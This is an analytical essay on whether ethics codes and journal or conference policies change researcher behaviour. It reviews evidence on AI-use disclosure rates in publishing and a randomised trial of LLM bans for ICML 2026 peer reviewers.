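Surveys can't easily reveal what researchers think when they ignore a code. In *Researcher Perceptions of Ethical Guidelines and Codes of Conduct*, Giorgini and colleagues interviewed 64 faculty members at one American university, in fields ranging from dentistry to drama. They had participants choose the best responses to ethical dilemmas from their own field and then discuss their choices, without asking outright whether they followed the rules. This made it easier to see whether guidelines came up unprompted. They also examined when people used guidelines and why they didn't follow them, and attributed part of the problem to the way academic codes are written.

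*The Ethics Ecosystem* reports other interviews, in which researchers who study social media knew the main guidelines well but found them "deliberately grey". The guidelines listed questions for researchers to answer themselves. They also changed often, so a later edition could treat a previously acceptable practice as unreasonable. AI guidance that changes twice in five months is open to the same complaint.

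Making codes more specific would not please everyone. Most of the Swiss scientists interviewed for *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* doubted that a code of conduct would be useful, and many disliked the restrictive tone of existing codes. Some wanted a statement of values to help them think. Others wanted concrete rules but conceded that a code for all life scientists could hardly provide them. Many also doubted that anyone could enforce a code.

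Some decisions may be too ambiguous for a general rule. Rice University's *Ethics of research not so black and white* (2015) reports on 171 interviews with physicists in the United States and Britain, who saw many situations in research as ethical "gray areas".

Researchers may also accept a code but assume it is aimed at someone else. In *Bounded research ethicality*, researchers in Sweden read eight rules of good practice, such as telling the truth about one's research and openly accounting for methods. On average, they then rated themselves as better than others in their field at following the rules. Most people cannot be much better than their typical colleague, so reading the rules evidently did not make them see themselves accurately. This is a problem for prompting, which relies on people recognising that a rule applies to them.

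### Policies, forms and warnings

One trial in the Cochrane review tested something close to the junior researcher's dilemma. Graduate students read about a professor who took first authorship of a paper based on a student's dissertation. Some also learned of a professional policy that favoured the student. Knowing the policy made male students more likely to say they would report the professor and female students less likely. The policy didn't change what either group expected to happen after a report. The response rate was low, so the difference between men and women may not be reliable, but the trial doesn't support the idea that announcing a norm is enough to make people act on it.

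The evidence for prompts is somewhat better. In a trial by Marusic and others at a medical journal, authors described their contributions on one of three forms. One asked an open question, one gave a plain list to choose from, and one stated how many kinds of contribution were needed to meet the ICMJE's authorship criteria. Authors who received the third form failed the criteria less often than those who received the other two.

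However, authors filled in the form after they had finished the study, so the instructions could not have made anyone contribute more. The instructions may have helped authors remember what they did, or simply shown them which answer the journal wanted. Forms that prompt authors to disclose AI use raise the same doubt.

Evidence on threats of detection or punishment comes mostly from student essays. In a randomised trial, warning students that their teachers would use Turnitin, a program that finds copied text, had no effect on plagiarism. In a Croatian study, medical students copied less after a warning that teachers would check their essays and penalise plagiarism. Explaining plagiarism without the threat did not work as well. The Croatian result fits the idea that people respond more to penalties than to information, but the study compared students from different years, who may have differed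 in other ways.

Checking can also replace one problem with another. When students in another study used Turnitin's feedback to revise their essays, fewer submitted badly paraphrased passages, but more failed to cite their sources. The students seem to have fixed the matching words that the software could detect.

### Registered trials and promised data

Two publication rules show how differently researchers can respond to a requirement. Since 2005, ICMJE's member journals have considered a clinical trial's results only if researchers entered the trial in a public registry before the first patient joined. The aim is to stop researchers from hiding unfavourable trials or changing the main outcome after seeing the data.

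The rule covered new trials from July 2005, and trials already under way had until September. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) found that the number of entries in ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American registry, rose by 73% between May and October of that year, from 13,153 to 22,714. The registry had been open since 2000, so researchers could have registered much earlier. The timing strongly suggests that the journals' threat caused most of the rise.

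Compliance was still far from complete. Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009) examined 323 trials published in 2008 in three fields of medicine and found no registration for 28%. Only 46% had been registered before they ended, with the main outcome clearly stated, and in nearly a third of those the published outcomes differed from the registered ones. Many journals evidently did not confirm the registration number, which takes an editor a minute, or compare the registered outcomes with the paper, which takes longer.

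Promises to share data have fared much worse. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022) examined 3,556 articles that the publisher BioMed Central had published in January 2019. Of these, 96% contained the required statement on whether the data were available. In 1,792 articles, the authors had indicated that they would share their data. When Gabelica and colleagues requested it, 254 authors (14%) replied and 123 (7%) provided the data.

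Some of the others may have changed email address or thought the request unreasonable, so 7% may understate how many would help a colleague with a specific question. Even so, almost all of these articles included the statement, but their authors rarely kept the promise in it. An editor could see the statement before publication, but nobody tested the promise until later.

The two rules differ in more than the check before publication. Registering a trial takes a few hours, while preparing data for strangers can take days and may expose patients' details or help a competitor. Researchers who didn't register a trial also risked being unable to publish it in the most prestigious medical journals, and a 2007 American law later made registration compulsory for many trials. Authors who had promised to share their data were already published and risked almost nothing by ignoring an email asking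 for it.

A better comparison keeps the duty the same and changes only when authors have to fulfil it. In 2015 the psychology journal *Cognition* began requiring authors to make their data available as a condition of publication. Hardwicke and colleagues (2018) found that the share of articles stating that data were available rose from 25% to 78%. Among those articles, the share whose data others could reuse rose from 22% to 62%. Overall, about 6% of articles had reusable data before the rule and 49% did after it. The growing popularity of data sharing in psychology probably explains part of the rise, but a change this large suggests that it matters a great deal whether authors must act before publication.

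The remaining failures at *Cognition* suggest that it also matters what the journal checks. More than a third of the articles with a statement that data were available did not provide them in a usable form. Similarly, many trials were registered with outcomes that didn't match those in the published paper. Rules on AI disclosure could easily produce the same pattern, because an editor can see whether a paper contains a statement about AI but usually can't quickly find out whether it is true.

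## How many researchers disclose their AI use?

The best-known count of AI disclosure statements found them in 76 of 75,172 papers, or about 0.1%. Other counts range from 0.2% of the articles in a medical journal to 64% of submissions to a computer science conference. These figures are hard to compare because authors have to disclose AI use in different places and researchers have searched for the statements in different ways. The percentages are also of all papers, including those whose authors did not use AI.

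### He and Bu's study

The count of 76 comes from *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in February 2026. He and Bu studied 5,114 journals from the top quarter of their subject rankings. In January 2025, about 70% had an AI policy. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI writing help and two allowed it without disclosure. He and Bu found no policy at the other 1,529. By October, nearly 800 more required disclosure.

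He and Bu then estimated how much AI text appeared in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers that these journals published between January 2021 and June 2025. The amount rose steeply from 2023, at similar rates in journals with and without a policy. It rose fastest in the physical sciences, in countries where English is not the main language, and in journals that publish mostly open-access papers.

To count disclosures, He and Bu downloaded 164,579 full papers, of which 75,172 dated from 2023 or later. They used software to search the text for phrases such as an AI tool's name near the word "used", and an LLM to judge whether each passage disclosed AI help with writing. Only 76 papers contained such a statement, mostly in the acknowledgements. Such statements became more common over time, appearing in 0.01% of papers at the start of 2023 and 0.43% of those published between January and March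 2025. He and Bu compared the later figure with their estimate of AI text and concluded that one in 40 papers with statistical signs of AI use disclosed it.

### Estimating AI text from word frequencies

He and Bu used a method from Liang and colleagues (2025) that estimates the proportion of AI text in a large group of papers from the words the papers contain. They did not try to identify which papers used AI.

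LLMs favour certain words. Suppose that "pivotal" appears 10 times per 100,000 words in abstracts that people wrote and 110 times in abstracts that an LLM wrote, and that this year's abstracts contain it 30 times. If *a* is the share of text that came from an LLM, then:

30 = (1 − *a*) × 10 + *a* × 110

This gives *a* = 0.2, so a mixture of 80% human text and 20% AI text would explain the count. One word is unreliable evidence, because "pivotal" might become popular for other reasons. He and Bu therefore used all the adjectives in the abstracts and chose the value of *a* that made the whole pattern of frequencies most probable.

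A simpler approach, which needs no sample of AI text, projects a word's earlier trend forward and measures how far its actual frequency departs from that trend. Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, did this for 1.8 million articles in 256 engineering journals. In 2025, 31 words that LLMs tend to favour appeared about twice as often in abstracts as their earlier trend implied. From 2023 to 2025, "underscore" appeared 24 times as often. Four equally formal words that LLMs are not known for, including "moreover", became slightly less common relative to their trend, so academic prose had not simply become more formal.

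These methods are good at detecting changes in writing across a field, but less good at showing how many papers used AI. An estimate of 20% could mean that an LLM wrote a fifth of the abstracts in full, or that it wrote a fifth of every abstract. The methods also can't distinguish an author who asked an LLM to write a paragraph from one who asked it to correct the grammar and kept its characteristic words.

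The words that suggest AI use also change over time. In Cokyasar's data, the frequency of the 31 words peaked in June 2025 and had fallen by 12% by December. "Crucial" and "showcase" became less common in the second half of the year, while "paradigm" became more common. Researchers may have switched to newer models or deleted words that had become known as signs of AI use. A method calibrated on older AI text could mistake either change for a fall in AI use. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) similarly acknowledges that its method cannot distinguish a change in how many papers use LLMs from a change in how detectable the LLMs are.

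He and Bu checked their estimates with three other methods, which all showed a similar rise. This supports the trend more than the level, because two of those methods also count words, and any two measures that rise over the same period will correlate.

Estimates of how many papers use AI differ widely. According to Nanyang Technological University's *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026), an AI-text detector found at least one AI-written passage in 12.4% of the 2025 biomedical papers it analysed. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) estimated that 89% of open-access biomedical papers had an excess of LLM vocabulary by the end of 2025. These figures could both be roughly right, since a detector looks for passages that read as AI-written, while vocabulary can also reveal light editing. But a disclosure rate of 5% would imply far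 more undisclosed use under the second estimate than under the first.

### Problems with the headline figures

The 0.1% is a share of all papers, including those with no AI use to disclose. It is also weighted toward the earliest papers, since about 54% of the 75,172 papers appeared in 2023 and only 6% in 2025. Authors had written many of the 2023 papers before ChatGPT existed.

The search also missed some disclosures. He and Bu report statements in the methods and acknowledgements, but a few of the journals they studied ask for disclosure in the cover letter or the submission system, where readers never see it. One step in preparing the text seems to have deleted everything after the heading "References", where some journals print their acknowledgements. The papers they could download were also unusual, as two thirds came from journals in which more than three quarters of papers are open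 access.

Cokyasar's results suggest these limits matter. Cokyasar drew a random sample of 12,866 engineering articles, including ones behind a subscription, and read every stored document the software flagged as containing a disclosure. The share of articles disclosing AI help with writing was 1.1% in 2024 and 3.7% in 2025. At Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate declaration about generative AI, it was 7.0% in 2025. It was 1.4% at both Wiley and IEEE, and zero at two chemistry publishers. Without Elsevier, the overall 2025 figure falls to 1.3%. Cokyasar thinks He and Bu's figure is so much lower because their sample contained few subscription articles from Elsevier.

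The ratio of 40 to 1 has a different problem. He and Bu found disclosures in 0.43% of papers in the first quarter of 2025, so the ratio implies an AI share of about 17%:

0.43% × 40 = 17.2%

But the 17% is an estimated share of AI text across a group of abstracts, and the 0.43% is a share of papers. Dividing the first by the second gives the number of AI-assisted papers per disclosure only if each abstract was either all AI text or had none. If LLMs typically wrote half the text of each abstract they were used on, 34% of papers used one, and the ratio would be about 80 to 1. Disclosures that the search missed would lower the ratio.

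The 0.43% also rests on at most about 19 disclosures among the sample's 4,513 papers from 2025. Because of sampling error alone, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 25 to 70, even if the 17% were exactly right. The ratio also doesn't show that 39 authors in 40 broke a rule. Some published in journals without a policy, and others may have used AI only for light editing, which many publishers exempt.

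He and Bu's comparison of journals with and without policies is weaker still as evidence that policies fail. They know which journals had a policy in 2025 but not when each policy began. A paper from March 2023 therefore counts as published under a policy even if the journal adopted the policy in December 2024. Their statistical test found no significant difference in the growth of AI text, but it compared only a few dozen noisy monthly figures per group and could have missed a moderate effect. Almost all the journals that allow AI let authors use it for writing and editing, so there was little reason to expect less AI text in those journals. He and Bu accept that these policies may aim to regulate AI use rather than prevent it.

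A fairer test of a disclosure policy is whether more authors disclose. Two thirds of the 76 papers with a disclosure statement appeared in journals with a policy, about the same as the share of all journals that have one. This gives little sign that the policies helped, though 76 papers are too few to support a firm conclusion. Disclosure became more common as policies spread, but Mirończuk points out that the analysis does not establish that the policies caused the increase.

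### What happens when journals ask directly

Some publishers ask every author about AI use at submission. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) requires disclosure at this point and has also checked its submissions for AI text. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran manuscripts submitted to ten AACR journals through a detector made by Pangram Labs. It flagged 23% of the 11,959 abstracts from 2024 and 10% of the methods sections. False alarms explain little of this, because the detector flagged only 0.2% of abstracts submitted before ChatGPT's release. The share of flagged abstracts ranged from about 12% to 33% across journals.

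Nature's *AI tool detects LLM-generated text in research papers and peer reviews* reports that in early 2025, the detector flagged 36% of 7,177 manuscripts, while authors disclosed AI use in 9% of submissions. This disclosure rate is about 20 times the rate He and Bu found in papers published around the same time.

If every author who disclosed AI use had submitted a flagged manuscript, a quarter of the flagged manuscripts would have come with a disclosure. The real share is probably lower, because an author may disclose AI help too slight for a detector to flag. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found 15 articles in *JAMA Network Open* that disclosed AI writing help, and a different detector flagged only six of them. If the same proportion held at the AACR, about 10% of its flagged manuscripts would have come with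 a disclosure.

*JAMA Network Open* also offers the best available comparison between what authors tell a journal and what readers see. Its publisher, the JAMA Network, began asking authors about AI in August 2023. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, reports that authors declared AI use in 4.1% of submissions to the journal between September 2023 and May 2025. Wolfrath and colleagues searched the acknowledgements of 7,251 articles the journal published from January 2022 to March 2025 and found AI use disclosed in 15 (0.2%).

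Differences in timing and in what was counted explain part of this gap. About half of the published articles appeared before the journal started asking about AI use. If all 15 disclosures came after that point, the rate from then on was about 0.4%. Wolfrath and colleagues also counted only help with writing, which made up roughly 58% of the declared uses across the JAMA Network. Applying that proportion to the 4.1% gives about 2.4%, still six times the 0.4% rate.

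Authors' answers may not always reach the printed article, and the search looked only for the names of particular AI tools. Papers that declared AI use were also less likely to be published. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), a news report on two studies in *JAMA*, reports that disclosure was more common among manuscripts that the JAMA Network rejected or authors withdrew before review than among those it accepted or sent back for revision.

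The table puts these counts beside others from recent years.

| Papers | Where authors disclosed AI use | Share disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| *JAMA Network Open*, published January 2022 to March 2025 | Acknowledgements | 0.2% |
| He and Bu's sample, published January to March 2025 | Mostly acknowledgements | 0.43% |
| 24 medical education journals, published January to July 2025 | Mostly acknowledgements | 2.5% |
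| Engineering journals, published in 2025 | In the paper, often in a separate declaration | 3.7% |
| 49 BMJ Group journals, submitted April to November 2024 | Question at submission | 5.7% |
| JAMA Network journals, submitted around October 2025 | Question at submission | 6.0% |
| AACR journals, submitted in early 2025 | Disclosure required at submission | 9% |
| EMNLP 2025, accepted papers | Checklist or main text | 40% |
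| ICLR 2026, submissions | Separate section, encouraged | 64% |

Ans, Maggio and colleagues (2026) report the medical education figure in *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals*, and AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues report the BMJ Group figure in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*. Disclosure rates in other medical fields are similar. The University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB, 2025) reports that 1.7% of nearly 2,000 radiology papers disclosed AI use, and *Lexical Diffusion* found disclosures in 28 of 633 articles (4.4%) in the journal *Ophthalmology Science*.

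Among the journals, those that ask about AI use at submission have the highest disclosure rates, which suggests that asking helps. The difference between Elsevier and other engineering publishers also suggests this. But nobody assigned journals to ask or not to ask, and the counts cover different fields and dates. Asking also can't fully explain the AACR's rate, because the JAMA Network asks too and its rate had reached only 4.2% by May 2025.

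Disclosure is much more common in computer science. Mohapatra and Pruthi found disclosures in 64% of 19,525 submissions to ICLR 2026 and in 40% of 3,216 papers accepted by EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology, although neither conference strictly enforced its disclosure policy. Computer scientists probably use LLMs more than doctors do, and they may also be less embarrassed about it.

Readers may learn little even when disclosure rates are high. Of the ICLR statements, 96.5% mentioned editing the paper and 16.1% mentioned code, while only 2.1% mentioned synthetic data, the use that computer scientists most wanted authors to disclose. Authors may edit with AI far more often than they generate data with it, but they may also prefer to report the most innocent use. Similarly, in medical education, Ans and colleagues found that the typical statement named the tool, accepted responsibility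 and described the use superficially, which they call "safe" disclosure.

### Why authors stay silent

He and Bu suggest that authors may not know the rules, may be unsure what counts, or may fear that editors and reviewers will think less of their work. Press coverage emphasised this fear, as in Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026). But He and Bu counted statements and did not ask authors about their motives, so their data cannot show which explanation matters most, though comparing the journals gives some clues.

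**Ignorance of the rule** may explain many of the missing statements in journals whose policy is on a web page that authors have little reason to open. It is a poor explanation at the BMJ Group or the JAMA Network, where everyone who submits a paper has to answer a question about AI. However, one person usually answers for the whole team and may not know that a co-author used ChatGPT. AlFayyad and colleagues found that papers with more authors were very slightly less likely to come with a disclosure, which fits this idea.

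**Unclear thresholds** for disclosure remain a problem even when a journal asks about AI use. Most researchers in the Oxford University Press survey were unsure what to disclose. *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions* favours this explanation, suggesting that authors disagree about which uses they should disclose. Most AI use in papers seems to be language help, which is where the rules are least clear. Of the BMJ Group authors who disclosed AI use, 87% had used it to improve their writing. Others who did the same may have thought it too minor to mention, and some publishers' rules don't require them to disclose it.

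Some authors may understand the disclosure rule but consider it unnecessary. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a survey of 777 researchers by Yusuf and colleagues, in which possible reasons for not disclosing included authors' judgement that their use was appropriate and a sense that using AI had become normal. Clearer wording would not change these authors' minds, but a reason to disclose might. Ma, Zhang and Wisnicki (2025) also found, in *Disclosing Generative AI Use in Digital Humanities Research*, that scholars who accept the importance of disclosure seldom practise it.

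**Fear of stigma** is a plausible reason for not disclosing, since many researchers in the Oxford survey reported it. Disclosure was more common among papers the JAMA Network rejected before review, which could mean that editors penalise it. But at the AACR, manuscripts with AI text were also rejected more often before peer review, and most of those didn't disclose any AI use. Weaker papers may be more likely to contain AI text, which could explain the higher rejection rates without a penalty for disclosure. The data can't rule out either explanation.

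**No one checks** for undisclosed AI use, so an author who says nothing usually risks very little. Roy Perlis, who led the JAMA Network study, told MedPage Today that "we simply have to trust authors to be honest". The *Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions*, one of the two journals in He and Bu's sample that allow AI without disclosure, doesn't ask authors to report AI use because its editors cannot screen for it consistently. But a lack of checks is not enough on its own to stop authors from disclosing, since most ICLR authors disclosed AI use without strict enforcement.

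Authors seem most willing to disclose AI use when a form or template reminds them and their colleagues also disclose it. Most medical journals meet at most the first condition. Disclosure is becoming more common even there, with the JAMA Network's rate rising from 1.7% to 6.0% in a little over two years. Some of that rise must reflect growing AI use, so it doesn't show that the average AI user has become more candid. To find that out, a journal could confidentially survey a random sample of its authors about whether they used AI and for what, then compare their replies with what they declared at submission. The survey should come after publication, when the answers could no longer affect the decision on their paper.

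## Does a rule on AI change what researchers do?

A count of disclosure statements cannot show whether a rule works, because nobody knows how the same authors would have behaved without it. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial among the peer reviewers of a large computer science conference in 2026. Reviewers who were banned from using LLMs used AI less than reviewers under a looser rule, but many still used it, and the conference accepted almost the same share of papers under both rules.

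### Why comparing journals cannot settle it

He and Bu found that AI text grew about as fast in journals with an AI policy as in journals without one. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the policies, because journals choose whether to adopt one. Suppose AI text would have risen from 5% to 25% in one group of journals, but a policy held it to 20%. Suppose also that it rose from 5% to 20% in a second group, where editors saw less of a problem and adopted no policy. The two groups would look identical, although the policy had prevented a quarter of the rise in the first.

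*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of research on AI in publishing, notes that measuring a policy's effect requires its adoption date, which He and Bu lacked, and the earlier trend in AI use. It cites a letter by Wang, "Policy snapshots cannot establish journal AI-policy failure", and He and Bu's reply, "Policy failure can be assessed from observed outcomes". The titles suggest that the two sides mean different things by failure. If a journal wanted to keep AI text out, the spread of AI text shows that it didn't succeed, but not whether its policy had any effect. He and Bu's original paper is more cautious than the title of their reply. It notes that some policies were probably too recent to have affected papers that take months to publish.

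With adoption dates, a better study could compare each journal before and after its policy with journals that had not yet adopted one. Even then, editors might adopt a policy because they had just seen a surge of AI text, which would make the policy look useless or harmful. Assigning rules at random removes this problem because the groups will be alike on average in workload, command of English, enthusiasm for AI and everything else, including things nobody measured. Any later difference too large to be due to chance must then come from the rule.

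### Two rules at one conference

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference that received 24,661 papers and had 17,886 reviewers. ICML had forbidden all reviewers to use LLMs in 2025. For 2026, the organisers wrote two rules.

ICML's stricter rule banned LLMs at every stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use in tools such as search engines and grammar checkers. The permissive rule let reviewers give the paper to a privacy-compliant LLM and ask it to explain difficult passages, look for related work, and polish a review they had written. They could not ask it to summarise the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors, or write the review. Both rules resemble ones in use elsewhere. The computer vision conferences CVPR and ECCV banned reviewers from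 using LLMs in 2026, while NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, allowed them in 2025 for help in understanding concepts.

The rule that applied to each reviewer appeared on their reviewing page and at the bottom of the first page of every paper, and reviewers had to affirm in each review that they had followed it. According to ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, a reviewer who broke the rule could have all their own submissions desk-rejected (rejected without a decision on their merits).

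The organisers did not assign the two rules purely at random. Authors required the ban for 29.4% of main-track papers and accepted either rule for the rest. Among reviewers who stated a preference, 16.2% wanted the ban, 33.9% wanted the permissive rule, and 49.9% were content with either. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody who strongly preferred the permissive rule was assigned the ban.

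Within those limits, the organisers randomised twice:

- **Papers.** Of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either rule, the organisers moved a random 10% (1,686) to the ban and left 15,191 under the permissive rule.
- **Reviewers.** Among reviewers who were content with either rule, and whose assigned papers all allowed both, the organisers put 1,008 under the ban and 912 under the permissive rule.

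The second comparison is the better test of behaviour because the reviewers were randomised, so only the rule differs. In the first, moving a paper to the ban also changed who reviewed it, since only reviewers under the ban could review it, and some of them had asked for the ban. Kim and colleagues also restricted the second comparison to 940 papers with at least one reviewer from each random group, so that neither group had better papers to review.

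### The effect on behaviour

Kim and colleagues took 500 reviews from each random group and ran them through Pangram, the AI-text detector that the AACR also uses. Pangram classed 48.2% of the reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% under the permissive rule:

48.2% − 35.4% = 12.8 percentage points

It classed the remaining reviews as AI-generated or mixed. That is 51.8% under the ban and 64.6% under the permissive rule, so the ban reduced AI-involved reviews by about a fifth:

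12.8 ÷ 64.6 = 19.8%

The 95% confidence interval for the fall is about 7 to 19 points, or 11% to 28% in relative terms. The true uncertainty is a little larger, because some reviewers probably wrote more than one of the sampled reviews. Even so, chance is very unlikely to explain the whole gap, so the rule changed what reviewers did.

Without random assignment, a comparison of the trial's reviewers would have overstated the effect of the rule. Pangram classed 59.0% of reviews as human-written among reviewers who wanted the ban and got it, and 29.0% among those who wanted the permissive rule and got it. This 30-point gap is more than twice the randomised effect, and much of it must reflect differences between the reviewers who choose each rule.

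The Pangram detector measures only the text of the review. If a reviewer used an LLM to understand a theorem and then wrote the review alone, the review would count as fully human-written, so the ban may have prevented some AI use that Pangram could not detect. But reviewers under the ban also had a reason to rewrite AI text to avoid detection. If many did so, the real effect was smaller than 12.8 points.

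Pangram also cannot show which kind of use the ban reduced. Kim and colleagues cite research in which detectors often classed human-written reviews as AI text after an LLM had polished them. The 12.8-point difference could therefore mostly reflect polishing, which the permissive rule allowed. This matters because ICML's top priority was to stop reviewers from having LLMs evaluate papers or write reviews, and polishing a finished review does neither.

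About half the reviews under the ban still showed signs of AI. False alarms on purely human text probably explain little of this, since Evanko and Di Natale found that the AACR's detector flagged only 4 of 12,908 reviewer comments from before ChatGPT. Grammar checkers may explain more, because the ban exempted them and many now contain an LLM. But they are unlikely to be the only explanation, since Pangram detected AI involvement in 41% of reviews even by people who had asked for the ban.

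### What reviewers admitted

After the reviewing ended, Kim and colleagues invited reviewers and the people who oversaw them to complete an anonymous survey, and 1,486 did. Among the reviewers, 732 said they had been under the ban and 425 under the permissive rule. The table shows their answers alongside the other measures.

| Measure of AI use | Ban | Permissive rule | Random groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
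| Reviews classed as AI-involved, randomised reviewers | 51.8% | 64.6% | Yes |
| Reviews classed as AI-involved, reviewers who got the rule they preferred | 41.0% | 71.0% | No |
| Reviewers who reported using an LLM | 22.5% | 91.5% | No |
| Reviews flagged by a check for hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% | No |

The survey suggests a far larger effect than the detector does, with a gap of 69 points between the two rules. Some of the difference is real, because the survey counts uses that leave no trace in the text, such as understanding the paper, which was the second most common use after polishing. But the survey gap doesn't measure the ban's effect, because many respondents had chosen their rule, and those who disliked LLMs had tended to choose the ban. The researchers also excluded reviewers whom the organisers had caught breaking the ban. Only about 7% of all reviewers answered, and winners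 of the conference's top reviewing award were over-represented (41% of respondents, against 25% of all reviewers), though adjusting for the awards barely changed the results. Finally, reviewers under the ban could report LLM use only by admitting to a breach, and anonymity only partly removes the reluctance to do so.

The reasons people gave for not using an LLM are more informative. Of the 609 non-users who gave reasons, about 376 (61.7%) cited the policy. Even if all of them were under the ban, they would be only about half of the 732 respondents in that group. Others thought they didn't need an LLM, distrusted its judgement or believed that people should do peer review, and many who cited the policy also gave such reasons. So the rule probably kept fewer people from using an LLM than the 69-point gap implies, though perhaps more than the detector can show.

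Reviewers also broke the permissive rule, with 36.5% of those under it reporting at least one use that it expressly forbade. The most common was asking an LLM for feedback, questions or edge cases to raise (24.2%), followed by drafting an outline or part of the review (16.2%) and identifying strengths or weaknesses (14.8%). Another 40.7% had used an LLM to check whether the paper was technically correct, which the rule did not mention. Respondents blamed heavy workloads, lack of time and uncertainty about what was allowed.

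The looser rule had the higher rate of breaches, possibly because a ban is easier to understand. A reviewer who is allowed to ask an LLM what a proof means already has the paper in the chat window, and might go on to ask whether the proof is right. But the reviewers under the looser rule were also keener on LLMs to begin with, so the survey cannot show that the rule led to more forbidden use.

Every ICML reviewer worked under a rule, so the trial compares a ban with limited permission and cannot show how reviewers would have behaved with no rule at all. The permissive rule may have prevented a good deal of delegation to AI or almost none.

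### Scores and decisions

The change in behaviour had almost no effect on the papers. These are the results for the papers that the organisers randomised:

| Outcome | Ban | Permissive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average confidence of reviewers (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average length of a review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
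| Quality as rated by area chairs (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Only the last two differences are clearly more than chance, and both are small. Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviewing of each paper, rated reviews under the permissive rule slightly higher, but about half of that advantage disappeared once Kim and colleagues allowed for length. An earlier experiment at another conference had found that evaluators gave higher marks to reviews that had been lengthened without adding information. Among the randomised reviewers, area chairs rated the two groups' reviews equally good, though those under the permissive rule were again slightly longer.

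*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes a study of a 2024 conference in which papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted, and borderline papers 4.9 points more likely. This gave reason to expect that a ban would affect scores. In the ICML trial, papers under the ban did very slightly better. The results may differ because the earlier study inferred who used AI rather than assigning it, so its AI users may have been lenient or hurried reviewers anyway. Models also changed between 2024 and 2026, and the ICML reviewers who could use an LLM were not supposed to let it judge the paper.

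The estimated effect is near zero, but sampling error alone means that the ban could have raised acceptance by up to 2.7 points or lowered it by up to 1.7. ICML had also said that it would compensate if scores differed systematically between the two rules. That could have hidden an effect on decisions, although the scores were so close that there was little to correct.

A more important limit is that the trial measured the effect of assigning a rule, and most reviewers' AI use may have been the same under either one. Among the randomised reviewers, the average score could have differed by up to about 0.07 points in either direction. If the rule changed AI involvement in only 12.8% of reviews, the scores in those reviews could have moved by much more:

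0.07 ÷ 0.128 ≈ 0.55 points

Half a point on a six-point scale could easily decide a borderline paper. If the rule changed as many reviews as the survey gap suggests, the same calculation gives a limit of only 0.1 points. The trial therefore shows that this ban made little difference to scores at this conference, but it is weaker evidence that AI makes little difference to a review.

### What is the ban for?

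Whether these results count against the ban depends on its purpose. If the organisers want fairer decisions or better reviews, the trial does not support the ban. The ban took away a tool that some reviewers found useful (76.3% of those who used an LLM said it saved them time) and produced no benefit that area chairs could see. But the trial did not measure whether reviews were right, because nobody checked how many real errors reviewers found under each rule. That comparison matters most for the quality of science.

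ICML also wanted to respect authors who do not want their papers fed to an LLM. Equal acceptance rates are irrelevant to that aim, just as a patient's right to confidentiality does not depend on whether a leak affects the treatment. What counts is whether reviewers comply, and a paper usually has about four of them. If each has a 22.5% chance of having used an LLM, as the survey suggests, the chance that at least one did is:

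1 − 0.775⁴ = 64%

Some of these reviewers will only have polished their own sentences, or used the LLM for a different paper, so the risk to any one manuscript is lower than this. Still, authors who required the ban could not safely assume that no reviewer had pasted their paper into a chatbot. A ban that most reviewers follow reduces AI use reasonably well but is a poor guarantee of confidentiality.

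A third aim is to keep people responsible for the judgement. Many non-users in the survey shared this aim, and some wanted to give other authors the kind of review they would want themselves. The trial provides less evidence here. Of the reviewers who used an LLM, 82.6% said they stood behind all the substantive claims in their reviews. But reviewers would say that anyway, and Kim and colleagues did not test whether the reviewers could defend those claims.

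### The AACR's ban

Medicine provides an example that covers a longer period. In late 2023, the AACR's journals prohibited reviewers from using generative AI, and Evanko and Di Natale counted the reviewer comments that an AI detector flagged before and after the ban. Detections fell in the last quarter of 2023, then resumed their steady rise.

The size of the fall is unclear. The published abstract puts it at more than 50%, but the counts it gives, 46 and 34, amount to a fall of 26%. The difference matters because, if reviewers had changed nothing and the number of reviews stayed the same, a drop from 46 to 34 would happen by chance nearly one time in five, while a drop of more than half would happen less than one time in a hundred. Neither figure is safe to use until the authors publish the underlying counts.

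The later rise is better documented. The detector flagged 348 of 7,211 reviewer comments in 2024 (4.8%), an average of 87 per quarter. If Evanko and Di Natale counted both periods in the same way, that is nearly twice the number before the ban. The ban may still have been having an effect, because AI use was growing quickly everywhere and might have grown faster among reviewers without it. The AACR applied the ban to all ten journals that Evanko and Di Natale studied, so they had no comparison group without a ban.

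The AACR's experience raises the question of whether a rule's effect lasts. The ICML trial cannot be used to test this, because its reviewers worked under their rule for a few months, with a reminder on every paper. A rule may have its greatest effect while it is new and prominent, and less once reviewers have forgotten the announcement or decided that nobody is checking.

### Do these reviewers stand for researchers in general?

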